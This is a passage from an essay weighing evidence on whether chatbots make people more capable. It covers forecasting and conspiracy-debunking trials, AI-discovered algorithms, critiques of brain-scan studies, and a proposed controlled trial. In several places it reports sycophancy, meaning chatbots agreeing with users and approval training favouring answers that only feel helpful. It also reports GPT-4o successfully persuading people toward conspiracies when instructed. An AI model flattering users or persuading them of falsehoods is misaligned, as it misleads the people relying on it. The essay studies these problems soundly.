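| All six | | | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

The careful assistant reduced people's error by 24% and the overconfident one by 28%, a difference that chance could easily explain. This is surprising because the overconfident assistant's own forecasts were much worse on five questions and slightly worse on the sixth. The Bitcoin question partly explains the result. Many people's answers were far too low, perhaps because they confused the network's computing power with the price of a bitcoin, and those with the overconfident assistant tended to guess higher. Without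 that question, the careful assistant reduced error by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, but Schoenegger and colleagues decided to exclude it only after seeing the data.

Even then, people forecast better with bad advice than with none. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model makes people think harder. The advice may also have told people roughly how large the answer was. Few people know whether the number of flights is in the thousands or the millions, so an estimate that is 46% too high can still help them avoid much larger errors. The median errors fit this explanation. Without the Bitcoin question, they were 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 with the careful assistant and 0.28 with the overconfident one. The overconfident assistant apparently made the typical forecast worse but prevented some of the largest mistakes.

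The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't rule out that people would have done better alone, though Schoenegger and colleagues think this unlikely. Stronger and weaker forecasters benefited about equally. The researchers also warn that the human contribution may not last. From about 1994 to 2004, a human partner could improve a chess program's results, but the programs then became much stronger than any human.

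### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether a chatbot could change the minds of people who had more reason than the forecasters to resist it, because they already believed the opposite of what it would tell them. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo received this description and instructions to persuade them that the theory was wrong, then replied to them over three rounds of a conversation that took about eight minutes. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with the same model.

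On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. After the first experiment, 27% of those who had discussed their theory no longer thought it more likely true than false, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect had not significantly faded when the researchers contacted these participants again after ten days and after two months. Even if the 14% who didn't respond had all returned to their original beliefs, the drop would still have been 12.7 points.

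The chatbot achieved this by disagreeing, the opposite of sycophancy, and its evidence seems to have mattered most. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people. Most versions worked, but the effect disappeared when the model offered no counterevidence. Rathje and colleagues likewise found that facts change beliefs more than validation does.

The figures in the original paper were slightly wrong. In June 2026 the journal *Science*, which published it, issued an expression of concern. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their exclusion rules inconsistently and that a programming error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data in September, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190. Belief still fell by about 20%, and the effect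 lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

The original team has also extended the method. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 presidential election. Conversations that addressed each person's own claim reduced confidence in that claim more than a plain statement that it was false, and the firmest believers changed most. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) reports a newer study in which a chatbot countered theories that were still emerging.

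The most serious objection is that the same method can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told GPT-4o to argue for or against it. Arguing against it lowered belief by 12.9 points, and arguing for it raised belief by 11.9. People rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger, and their trust in AI rose more after hearing them.

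In an experiment with a version of GPT-4o that had no safeguards, good arguments had only a slight advantage over bad ones. When the model argued against the conspiracy theory, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points, compared with 8% when it argued in favour. The advantage should have been clearer if the conversations had mainly helped people weigh evidence. The debunking conversations therefore made people's beliefs more accurate largely because researchers had told the model which side to take, and they don't show that people became better at judging arguments. Developers may still be able to give true claims a larger advantage, since telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information greatly reduced its power to promote conspiracies.

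### Two algorithms from 2026

The most impressive results people have produced with AI are in mathematics and theoretical computer science, which raises the question of how much the people contributed.

One result concerns the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to connect a set of towns as cheaply as possible, given the cost of laying a cable between each pair. Computer scientists wanted an algorithm that makes no random choices and runs in linear time, so that twice as many possible cables would take about twice as long. *Linear-Time Pointer-Machine Algorithms for Path-Evaluation Problems on Trees and Graphs* describes how close they had come. Karger, Klein and Tarjan had a linear-time algorithm, but it relied on random choices. Chazelle's algorithm made no random choices but was slower than linear time by a factor that grows extremely slowly. Pettie and Ramachandran had proved that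 theirs was as fast as possible, to within a constant factor, but nobody knew how fast that was.

Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a solution in November 2026. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes their account in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) and that their part was to verify, simplify and clarify. By their account, then, the model replaced them in finding the algorithm.

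The other result began with Anthropic's Claude. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps for *n* numbers, and after decades of small improvements many researchers assumed nobody could lower the exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers it to 1.9992. This would save only about 1% of the steps for a million numbers, and would halve them only for lists of more than 10³⁷⁶ numbers. The method also has enormous fixed overhead, so it has no practical use in its present form.

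Researchers had already shown that a fast algorithm for a certain problem about triangles in networks would also give a fast one for 3SUM, and they took this as evidence that the triangle problem was hard. Claude's algorithm solves a version of the triangle problem quickly, so the old proof now yields a faster algorithm for 3SUM. Similar proofs yield faster algorithms for finding shortest routes and for many other problems.

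The algorithm multiplies two large tables of numbers when only some entries of the result are needed. It starts from a method that Coppersmith published in 1982 and skips any step that serves only unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had themselves tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities, without success. The successful approach uses an identity that Schönhage published in 1981.

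Claude therefore did what the researchers had failed to do. It also verified the main results in Lean, so checking was not their main contribution either. They simplified and strengthened the algorithm, worked out further consequences, and wrote the central part for readers without specialist knowledge. With Claude they also produced slightly faster algorithms, but left these out because they were much more complicated. Their knowledge of the field seems to have made the result more useful than Claude's proof alone, which would be synergy. But nobody compared their paper with one that Claude had written by itself, and the division of labour may change as models get better at explaining. Others simplified the proof further in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), which appeared the same month.

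### Solving a problem and understanding it

Whether editing a machine's proof is a minor chore or the main part of the work depends on what mathematics is for. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) takes up this question in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on a public lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. He argues that solving problems used to be a good sign of progress because, to solve a hard one, people usually had to develop a technique, teach it to students and connect it with other work. If a machine supplies the solution, those other benefits may not follow.

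Tao divides problem solving into five stages: producing a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory that students learn. AI speeds up the first two most. Tao expects it to improve at explanation, but thinks the last two stages will remain slow because they depend on people. He predicts that proofs, once scarce, will become abundant and accumulate faster than anyone can absorb them. A database of problems posed by Paul Erdős already contains dozens of AI-generated submissions. For many of them, no expert has volunteered to check the proof, and some of the people who submitted them say they aren't qualified to check it themselves.

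Machine-written proofs can also be too smooth. A human author's struggle with a step usually shows in the text, perhaps as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, so readers know where to slow down. An AI-polished proof may make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones, making it "easy to read and hard to learn from". Students who read a chatbot's worked solutions have a similar problem.

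Tao therefore proposes that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would consider a proof incomplete if no human can explain it, even if a computer has verified it. Alman and Vassilevska Williams would presumably pass this test, unlike someone who only typed the request. Khanna, Putterman and Song would presumably pass too, if they understand the algorithm as well as their work on it suggests.

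Understanding an algorithm matters less when people want to run it, as they do with software for planning deliveries, because a correct algorithm works whether or not anyone understands it. Understanding matters more for the 3SUM algorithm, which nobody will run. That algorithm is valuable because researchers can draw conclusions from it about other problems, and they could do so only because earlier researchers had understood how the problems were connected. Tao makes a similar point about AI itself, which learned from theories that mathematicians had spent centuries organizing.

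### Has discovery accelerated?

Two famous results don't show how much AI has added overall, because companies announce successes and seldom mention failures. For *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), METR plotted every public series of discoveries it could find and looked for a change of slope around January 2026. This method measures the combined output of people and machines, whoever gets the credit. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

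| Series | In 2025 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws disclosed in cURL, a data-transfer program | 9 | 36 by 24 June |
| Security flaws disclosed in OpenSSL, encryption software | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
| Security flaws disclosed in the Firefox browser | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
| Security flaws disclosed by Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August |
| New papers in combinatorics, per month | 368 on average | 743 in July |

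The discovery of security flaws accelerated sharply, but many of the extra flaws were minor, and the number that attackers were known to have exploited grew much more slowly. People may also have found more flaws because they spent far more money looking for them.

METR found that AI had probably accelerated mathematics, but the effect was hard to measure because a count of papers doesn't show their value. AI had helped solve three problems from five well-known lists of open questions, which METR called weak evidence. The evidence is stronger now because the Riemann hypothesis, which was on three of those lists, was proved with AI in November.

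METR found no clear acceleration in seven optimization series, including the speed of training a small language model, the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the best proven limit on the work needed to multiply large tables of numbers. AI had set a few records in these series. METR found the lack of acceleration puzzling because researchers had reported easy successes with AI on such problems. Companies may be keeping their best improvements secret. The 3SUM and spanning-tree algorithms came later and don't belong to any of the seven series, so they don't resolve the puzzle.

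### What the successes have in common

Checks that don't depend on the user's opinion help explain the results in mathematics, and can even make up for a user's lack of expertise. In Anthropic's account of its Riemann result, quoted by METR, a staff member who was not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and left the mathematical choices to the model. Allan Brooks, the recruiter who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, wasn't a mathematician either, but he relied on the chatbot's assurance that his theory was sound.

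But such a check is not enough to produce discoveries. Anyone can time a program or play Stockfish against an older version, yet progress in those series did not speed up. A check isn't always necessary either, since the forecasters could not check their answers when they gave them. They also didn't need expertise or a chatbot that challenged them. Challenging the user did help in the conspiracy conversations, but only because the model was arguing for the truth.

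A better explanation may be that people gain when the model's contribution is more accurate than what they would otherwise have relied on and something limits the damage from its mistakes. In mathematics a proof checker or an expert limits the damage, and in the conspiracy experiments the researchers' instructions did. The overconfident forecasting assistant fits this explanation least well, because it gave poor advice to ordinary people who couldn't check it. On some questions, such as the number of flights, even poor advice may have been better than a guess. Anyone can look up both the price of a dollar in roubles and a share index, but people with the overconfident assistant had a higher average error than the control group on the exchange rate and did best of all on the index.

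## The burden of proof: who has to show what

Researchers have tested only a small part of what people do with chatbots. If nobody has tested whether a chatbot helps people draft a will, someone about to draft one still has to decide whether to believe it would help. A burden of proof is the obligation to supply evidence for a claim, together with a rule for what to believe until someone does.

### Argument, courts and medicines

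In ordinary argument, the burden of proof usually falls on whoever makes the claim. If they can't meet it, the claim is unproven but not necessarily false. Treating a claim as false because nobody has proved it, or as true because nobody has disproved it, is a fallacy called the argument from ignorance. But looking for evidence and failing to find it can count against a claim. Suppose a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a benefit if there is one, and a 5% chance of reporting one if there isn't. If the trial finds no benefit, someone who began with even odds should lower the chance of a benefit to about 17%. If nobody has run the trial, they should stay at 50%.

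A court can't leave a case open, so it needs a rule for inconclusive evidence. In a civil case the claimant usually has to show that her claim is more likely true than not, and she loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. A prosecutor needs much stronger evidence, because convicting an innocent person is a worse mistake than acquitting a guilty one. Sometimes the party with the burden can't get the evidence. A patent holder, for example, may be unable to prove that a rival used her manufacturing process, because only the rival knows what happens in his factory. Lawyers call a burden like hers a devil's proof. One remedy is to make the rival prove that he used a different process.

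American drug law puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, which since 1962 has had to show that a new drug is effective as well as safe. According to the ruling in *Edison Pharmaceutical Company Inc v. Food and Drug Administration*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse a drug because the company failed to submit "substantial evidence" of the claimed effect. The FDA doesn't have to prove the drug useless. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adequate and well-controlled studies*, a trial is meant to distinguish a drug's effect from spontaneous change, placebo effects and biased observation. A patient who recovers may credit the drug in any of these cases.

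How much evidence to require is partly a choice. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) describes a move from two main trials to one with supporting evidence. At the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to work in one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of appearing to work in two independent ones, but requiring the second trial also delays drugs that work.

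What to believe by default and who should pay for the evidence are separate questions. A neutral person's default belief about a chatbot should depend on what she knows about similar tools and tasks, and it needn't favour either side. Who should pay depends on who profits from the claim and who can easily get the evidence. Usually that is the developer, which has the usage records and could give users different versions at random. Outside researchers, much like the patent holder, can't easily get this evidence. Because the company has an interest in the result, independent researchers should design and score the trial even if the company pays for it. This doesn't require governments to ban chatbots until the trials are done, as they do with new drugs. People can reasonably use an unproven tool when a failure would do them little harm.

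### The sceptic's argument

A sceptic about amplification can argue as follows:

1. Users would feel helped whether or not the chatbot had helped them.
2. Developers train chatbots partly on approval, so training favours answers that produce this feeling.
3. Users often can't check answers outside their own field.
4. If the usual evidence for a claim would exist even if the claim were false, the claim needs other evidence.

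Anyone who claims that chatbots amplify intelligence has to show it with outcomes that don't depend on the user's opinion, such as scores on the tests of augmentation, synergy and retained skill.

**Feeling helped.** People do notice some differences. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who had worked without AI correctly reported that they had learned more. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found a chatbot less useful when it was more sycophantic. The sceptic can accept this and make the weaker claim that nobody can interpret a survey of satisfied users without knowing how many would report being satisfied even if the chatbot had not helped. A larger survey would not provide that figure, but a trial with a sham assistant could.

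**Training on approval.** Training models on people's approval would do no harm if people approved only of answers that helped them, and they often do prefer such answers. Sharma and colleagues found that people comparing answers were more likely to prefer one if it was truthful. Developers also train models on tasks such as programming, where they can test whether the answer works. Training therefore probably favours answers that help as well as answers that only feel helpful. But it still makes users' feeling of being helped a poorer measure of whether they were. Similarly, pupils prepared for one particular exam may learn a good deal, but their marks in that exam will probably exaggerate how much.

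**Checking answers.** How often users can check an answer depends on what they ask for. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'* describes an analysis of ChatGPT use in which 42% of work-related messages concerned writing, mostly editing. Someone who has written a letter can compare the edited version with her own and see whether it still says what she meant. Her opinion that it has improved is reasonable evidence, so the sceptic's premise fails here. But the same analysis found that people mostly use ChatGPT as they used Google, for general information and advice. Someone who asks for information usually doesn't already know the answer.

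Users' belief that a chatbot has made them more capable is not enough to show that it has. People can believe readers who say a book taught them something without demanding a trial, because they have other evidence about books. Schools set exams instead of asking pupils whether they understood, and someone who has read a manual can go and repair the boiler. The evidence required should also be in proportion to the claim. Someone who says she enjoys talking to a chatbot can be taken at her word, but a company that tells a government its chatbot will make every pupil more capable needs more evidence than the pupils' enthusiasm.

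The argument therefore supports only the modest conclusion that user satisfaction deserves little weight where users can't check the answers. Concluding from it that chatbots fail to help would be an argument from ignorance.

### Claims of harm carry a burden too

The sceptic's principle applies equally to people who say that chatbots weaken the mind, so someone who dismisses one user's feeling of being helped can't rely on another user's feeling of having become lazy. Some of the evidence that chatbots weaken the mind consists of such feelings. *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers* (2025) relied entirely on participants' own reports of how mentally engaged they had been. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* likewise measured only how people rated their own thinking, and warns readers not to infer any change in ability.

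The best-known claim of harm comes from *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, which Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, a team led from the MIT Media Lab, posted online in June 2025, before peer review. They randomly assigned 54 people from five universities around Boston to write essays with GPT-4o, with a search engine that gave no AI answers, or with no tools. Each person wrote three 20-minute essays on topics from an American university admission test, in sessions spread over four months. Participants wore 32 electrodes that recorded an electroencephalogram (EEG), which measures the voltage changes that brain activity produces. The researchers used these recordings to estimate connectivity, or how strongly signals in different parts of the brain influenced one another.

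Connectivity was strongest in people without tools and weakest in ChatGPT users. The researchers also asked each participant to quote a sentence from the essay they had just written. The table shows how many of the 18 people in each group quoted one correctly.

| Session | ChatGPT | Search engine | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 15 | 16 |
| Second | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Third | 12 | 16 | 16 |

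The gap shrank once people knew the question was coming. Quoting also tests memory for exact words, and people remember fewer of them from a text they didn't compose, though they may still understand the argument.

An optional fourth session came closest to testing for lasting harm. Eighteen people returned to write again on one of their earlier topics, with the ChatGPT group and the group without tools swapping conditions. The former ChatGPT users showed less connectivity than the group without tools had reached by its third essay, but more than that group had shown in its first. The comparison with the first essay is arguably fairer, since both groups were then writing their first unaided essay of the study. Teachers and an AI judge also gave the former ChatGPT users' essays high marks. Green, a neuroscientist quoted in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*,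 adds that rewriting an old essay may draw on different mental resources from writing a new one.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that the study needed about 159 participants for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The usual target is 80%, but the 18 people in the fourth session are too few by either standard. They also point out that two passages in the paper give opposite results for quoting in that session. The study's researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes. Even if the tools made no difference, about 50 of 1,000 tests would look significant at the usual 5% threshold, and the paper doesn't explain clearly how the researchers corrected for this.

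It is also unclear what more connectivity would mean. Kosmyna told *Nature*, in an article reprinted by Scientific American, that more brain activity can indicate deeper engagement, inefficient thinking or overload. Goedecke, in *Is this your brain on ChatGPT?*, notes that a Google search activates more of the brain than reading a book does, yet nobody takes this as evidence that books make people less intelligent.

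Kosmyna said that the study had not shown any "dumbness in the brain" and could not address the long-term effects of habitual use. In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) asked journalists to avoid words such as "dumb", "harm" and "terrifying findings". But within a month AIwire published *AI Is Making Us Dumber, MIT Researchers Find* (2025). More than a year later, Betts (2026), in *Scientists Scanned ChatGPT Users' Brains In A Groundbreaking Study*, covered the results under a headline that called them "horrifying". An alarming Twitter thread had about 17 million impressions in a day, according to The BS Detector's *The Cognitive Debt of Digging Through Preprints*.

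Academic papers have misdescribed the study too. *Prober.ai* (2026) reports that the effect persisted when participants used ChatGPT as a "thinking partner", but the study's protocol contains no such instruction. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) says that every participant wrote essays and computer code under all three conditions, with GPT-3.5. Nobody wrote code, the model was GPT-4o, and each participant stayed in one condition for the first three sessions.

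The researchers are partly responsible for the exaggeration. Their abstract describes ChatGPT users as performing worse over four months "at all levels: neural, linguistic, scoring", although each person wrote for only about an hour in that time. Their title also refers to the accumulation of "cognitive debt". *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) traces the debt metaphor to Cunningham, who used it in 1992 for releasing software early to save time, which slows the team's work later. To show a debt of this kind, researchers would have to follow people until the later harm appeared. *The critical-thinking paradox in generative AI-integrated learning* treats the cycle of cognitive debt as a hypothesis. According to *MIT Study Finds ChatGPT Can Harm Critical Thinking Over Time* (Mello, 2025), Kosmyna said she had not waited for peer review because she feared that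 a policymaker might act within six to eight months. Such urgency can justify acting on weak evidence without making it stronger.

Claims about flattery can likewise go beyond their evidence. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* presents a mathematical model and the experiments by Cheng and colleagues as "formal proof" that sycophantic AI is eroding people's grip on reality. But a mathematical proof shows only what follows from the model's assumptions, and the experiments measured attitudes after brief exposure.

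Two other studies offer better evidence of harm than the essay study. In Barcaui's randomized trial, which *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) summarizes, undergraduates with unrestricted access to ChatGPT scored lower on a test 45 days later than those who had studied by traditional methods. In another MIT study, described in MIT News' *AI's impact on cognitive ability*, people who relied on AI to verify facts became 15% worse at detecting fake news without it. Both studies tested skills that people want to have without AI. Such research is still scarce. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* classed only three of 15 articles on cognitive overreliance as experiments, and concluded that nobody had yet investigated the long-term effects.

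### Old trials and a billion users

Many of the trials used models that companies have since replaced. Whether an old result still applies depends on what caused it. If people did badly because the model gave wrong answers, the result applies less to a more accurate model. If pupils learned little because they copied solutions, greater accuracy is no reason to expect them to learn more, and they may copy even more often. Anyone who dismisses an old trial should therefore say which cause has changed. Old successes need the same scrutiny, since a newer model may be more accurate but also more agreeable.

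Requiring a new trial of every model before believing anything would set a burden of proof that no one could meet. According to Transformer, studies of brain activity often take three years or more from conception to publication, and by then the model is out of date. Researchers could instead repeat one design every year with current models, so that only the first trial needs long preparation.

More than a billion people use chatbots voluntarily, which is evidence that they get something they want, though that may be saved effort or company. Where failure is obvious, voluntary use is also fairly good evidence that chatbots really help. If chatbots usually wrote programs that didn't run, programmers would stop using them to write code. But someone who gets plausible but bad advice about her pension may not find out for 20 years, and until then she has no reason to stop using the chatbot.

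The history of medicines shows that popularity is a poor guide to whether a drug works. When Congress began to require proof of effectiveness in 1962, thousands of drugs were already on sale, and their makers got two years to produce the evidence, according to a court opinion published by FindLaw. By 1984 the FDA had dealt with 3,443 products and found 2,225 effective and 1,051 not effective, although people had been buying both kinds. But a lack of good trials didn't show that a drug was useless.

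### A trial that both sides could accept

A decisive trial would give adults problems outside their field, such as whether a tenant can recover a deposit or whether a medical study supports a newspaper's claim. Each person would first write down a tentative answer, so that the chatbot had something to agree with. They would then receive one of four kinds of help at random.

| Group | Help |
|---|---|
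| No AI | A search engine without AI answers |
| Sham | The same search engine, presented as an AI that chooses the best pages for the user |
| Default chatbot | A current leading model with its ordinary settings |
| Non-sycophantic chatbot | The same model, adjusted so that its verdict doesn't depend on the user's opinion |

Comparing the sham group with the group without AI would show the effect of expectation, and comparing the two chatbots would show the effect of agreement, provided that the chatbots are equally friendly and write answers of similar length. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes a similar project, which gives people AI tools tuned to different levels of sycophancy to find out when sycophancy helps or hurts, and for whom.

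Experts would score the answers without knowing which help each person had received. The teachers in the essay study recognized essays written with ChatGPT, so participants should enter a decision and brief reasons on a form instead of writing an essay. They would also state how confident they were in each answer and how much they thought the help had improved their score. The researchers would test both chatbots alone on the same problems to check for synergy.

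Six weeks later, everyone would solve new problems of the same kind, first without help and then with the default chatbot. The unaided score would measure retained skill. Someone who regards the tool as part of the thinker would care more about the score with the chatbot, because it would show whether earlier practice makes people better at using the tool.

With 400 people per group, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups. The researchers would need to recruit about 2,000 people in all to allow for a fifth dropping out. They would also have to pay enough to keep people who dislike working without AI, because the absence of such people distorted METR's second experiment. If two groups had the same average score, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.14 to +0.14 standard deviations, so the trial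 could rule out all but a small effect. Before the trial began, both sides would publish what they expected and agree on how to interpret the results.

| Result | Position it would favour |
|---|---|
| Default chatbot beats no AI and sham, with no loss on the unaided test | Chatbots amplify what people can do |
| Default chatbot beats no AI and sham, but its users do worse on the unaided test | Chatbots improve performance at a cost in skill |
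| Default chatbot scores no better than sham, but its users feel much more capable | The sceptic is right about these tasks |
| Non-sycophantic chatbot beats the default one, but users prefer the default one | Agreement does harm, and users can't be relied on to notice |
| The two chatbots produce equal scores and equally accurate confidence | Sycophancy matters little for these tasks |
| Unaided scores are equal in all groups | Claims of lost skill fail over six weeks |

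Several of these results could occur together. A defender of chatbots could fairly object that the tasks were unusual, and a sceptic could fairly object that six weeks is too short a delay, so both sides should agree on the tasks and the delay before the trial starts. Even then, the trial would not show how growing up with a chatbot affects a child.

### A test for one person

Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot helps her can run a small trial on herself. She needs about 40 questions with reliable answers in a subject she doesn't know well, such as questions from past accountancy exams. For each question, she tosses a coin to decide whether to use the chatbot or a search engine without AI answers. She writes down her answer, her confidence and the time she took, and doesn't look at the official answers until she has finished every question. Before marking, she guesses her score for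 each method. If marking requires judgement, a friend can do it without knowing which method she used for each answer.

A month later she answers a new question on each of the 40 topics without help. If she does worse on the topics where she used the chatbot, she probably learned less from it. She can also test the chatbot for sycophancy in a few minutes. With memory switched off, she asks the same question in two new conversations, claims to believe opposite answers, and checks whether the chatbot's answer changes.

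Such a test can detect only large effects. If she gets 14 of 20 right with the chatbot and 10 of 20 without it, the measured benefit is 20 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about −10 to +50. She also knows which method she is using and may try harder with the one she prefers. What she learns from the chatbot on one question may help her answer a later one without it, which would hide part of its benefit. The exam papers may have been in the chatbot's training data. Exam questions also contain the relevant facts, which she would have to supply herself when asking about her own tax return.
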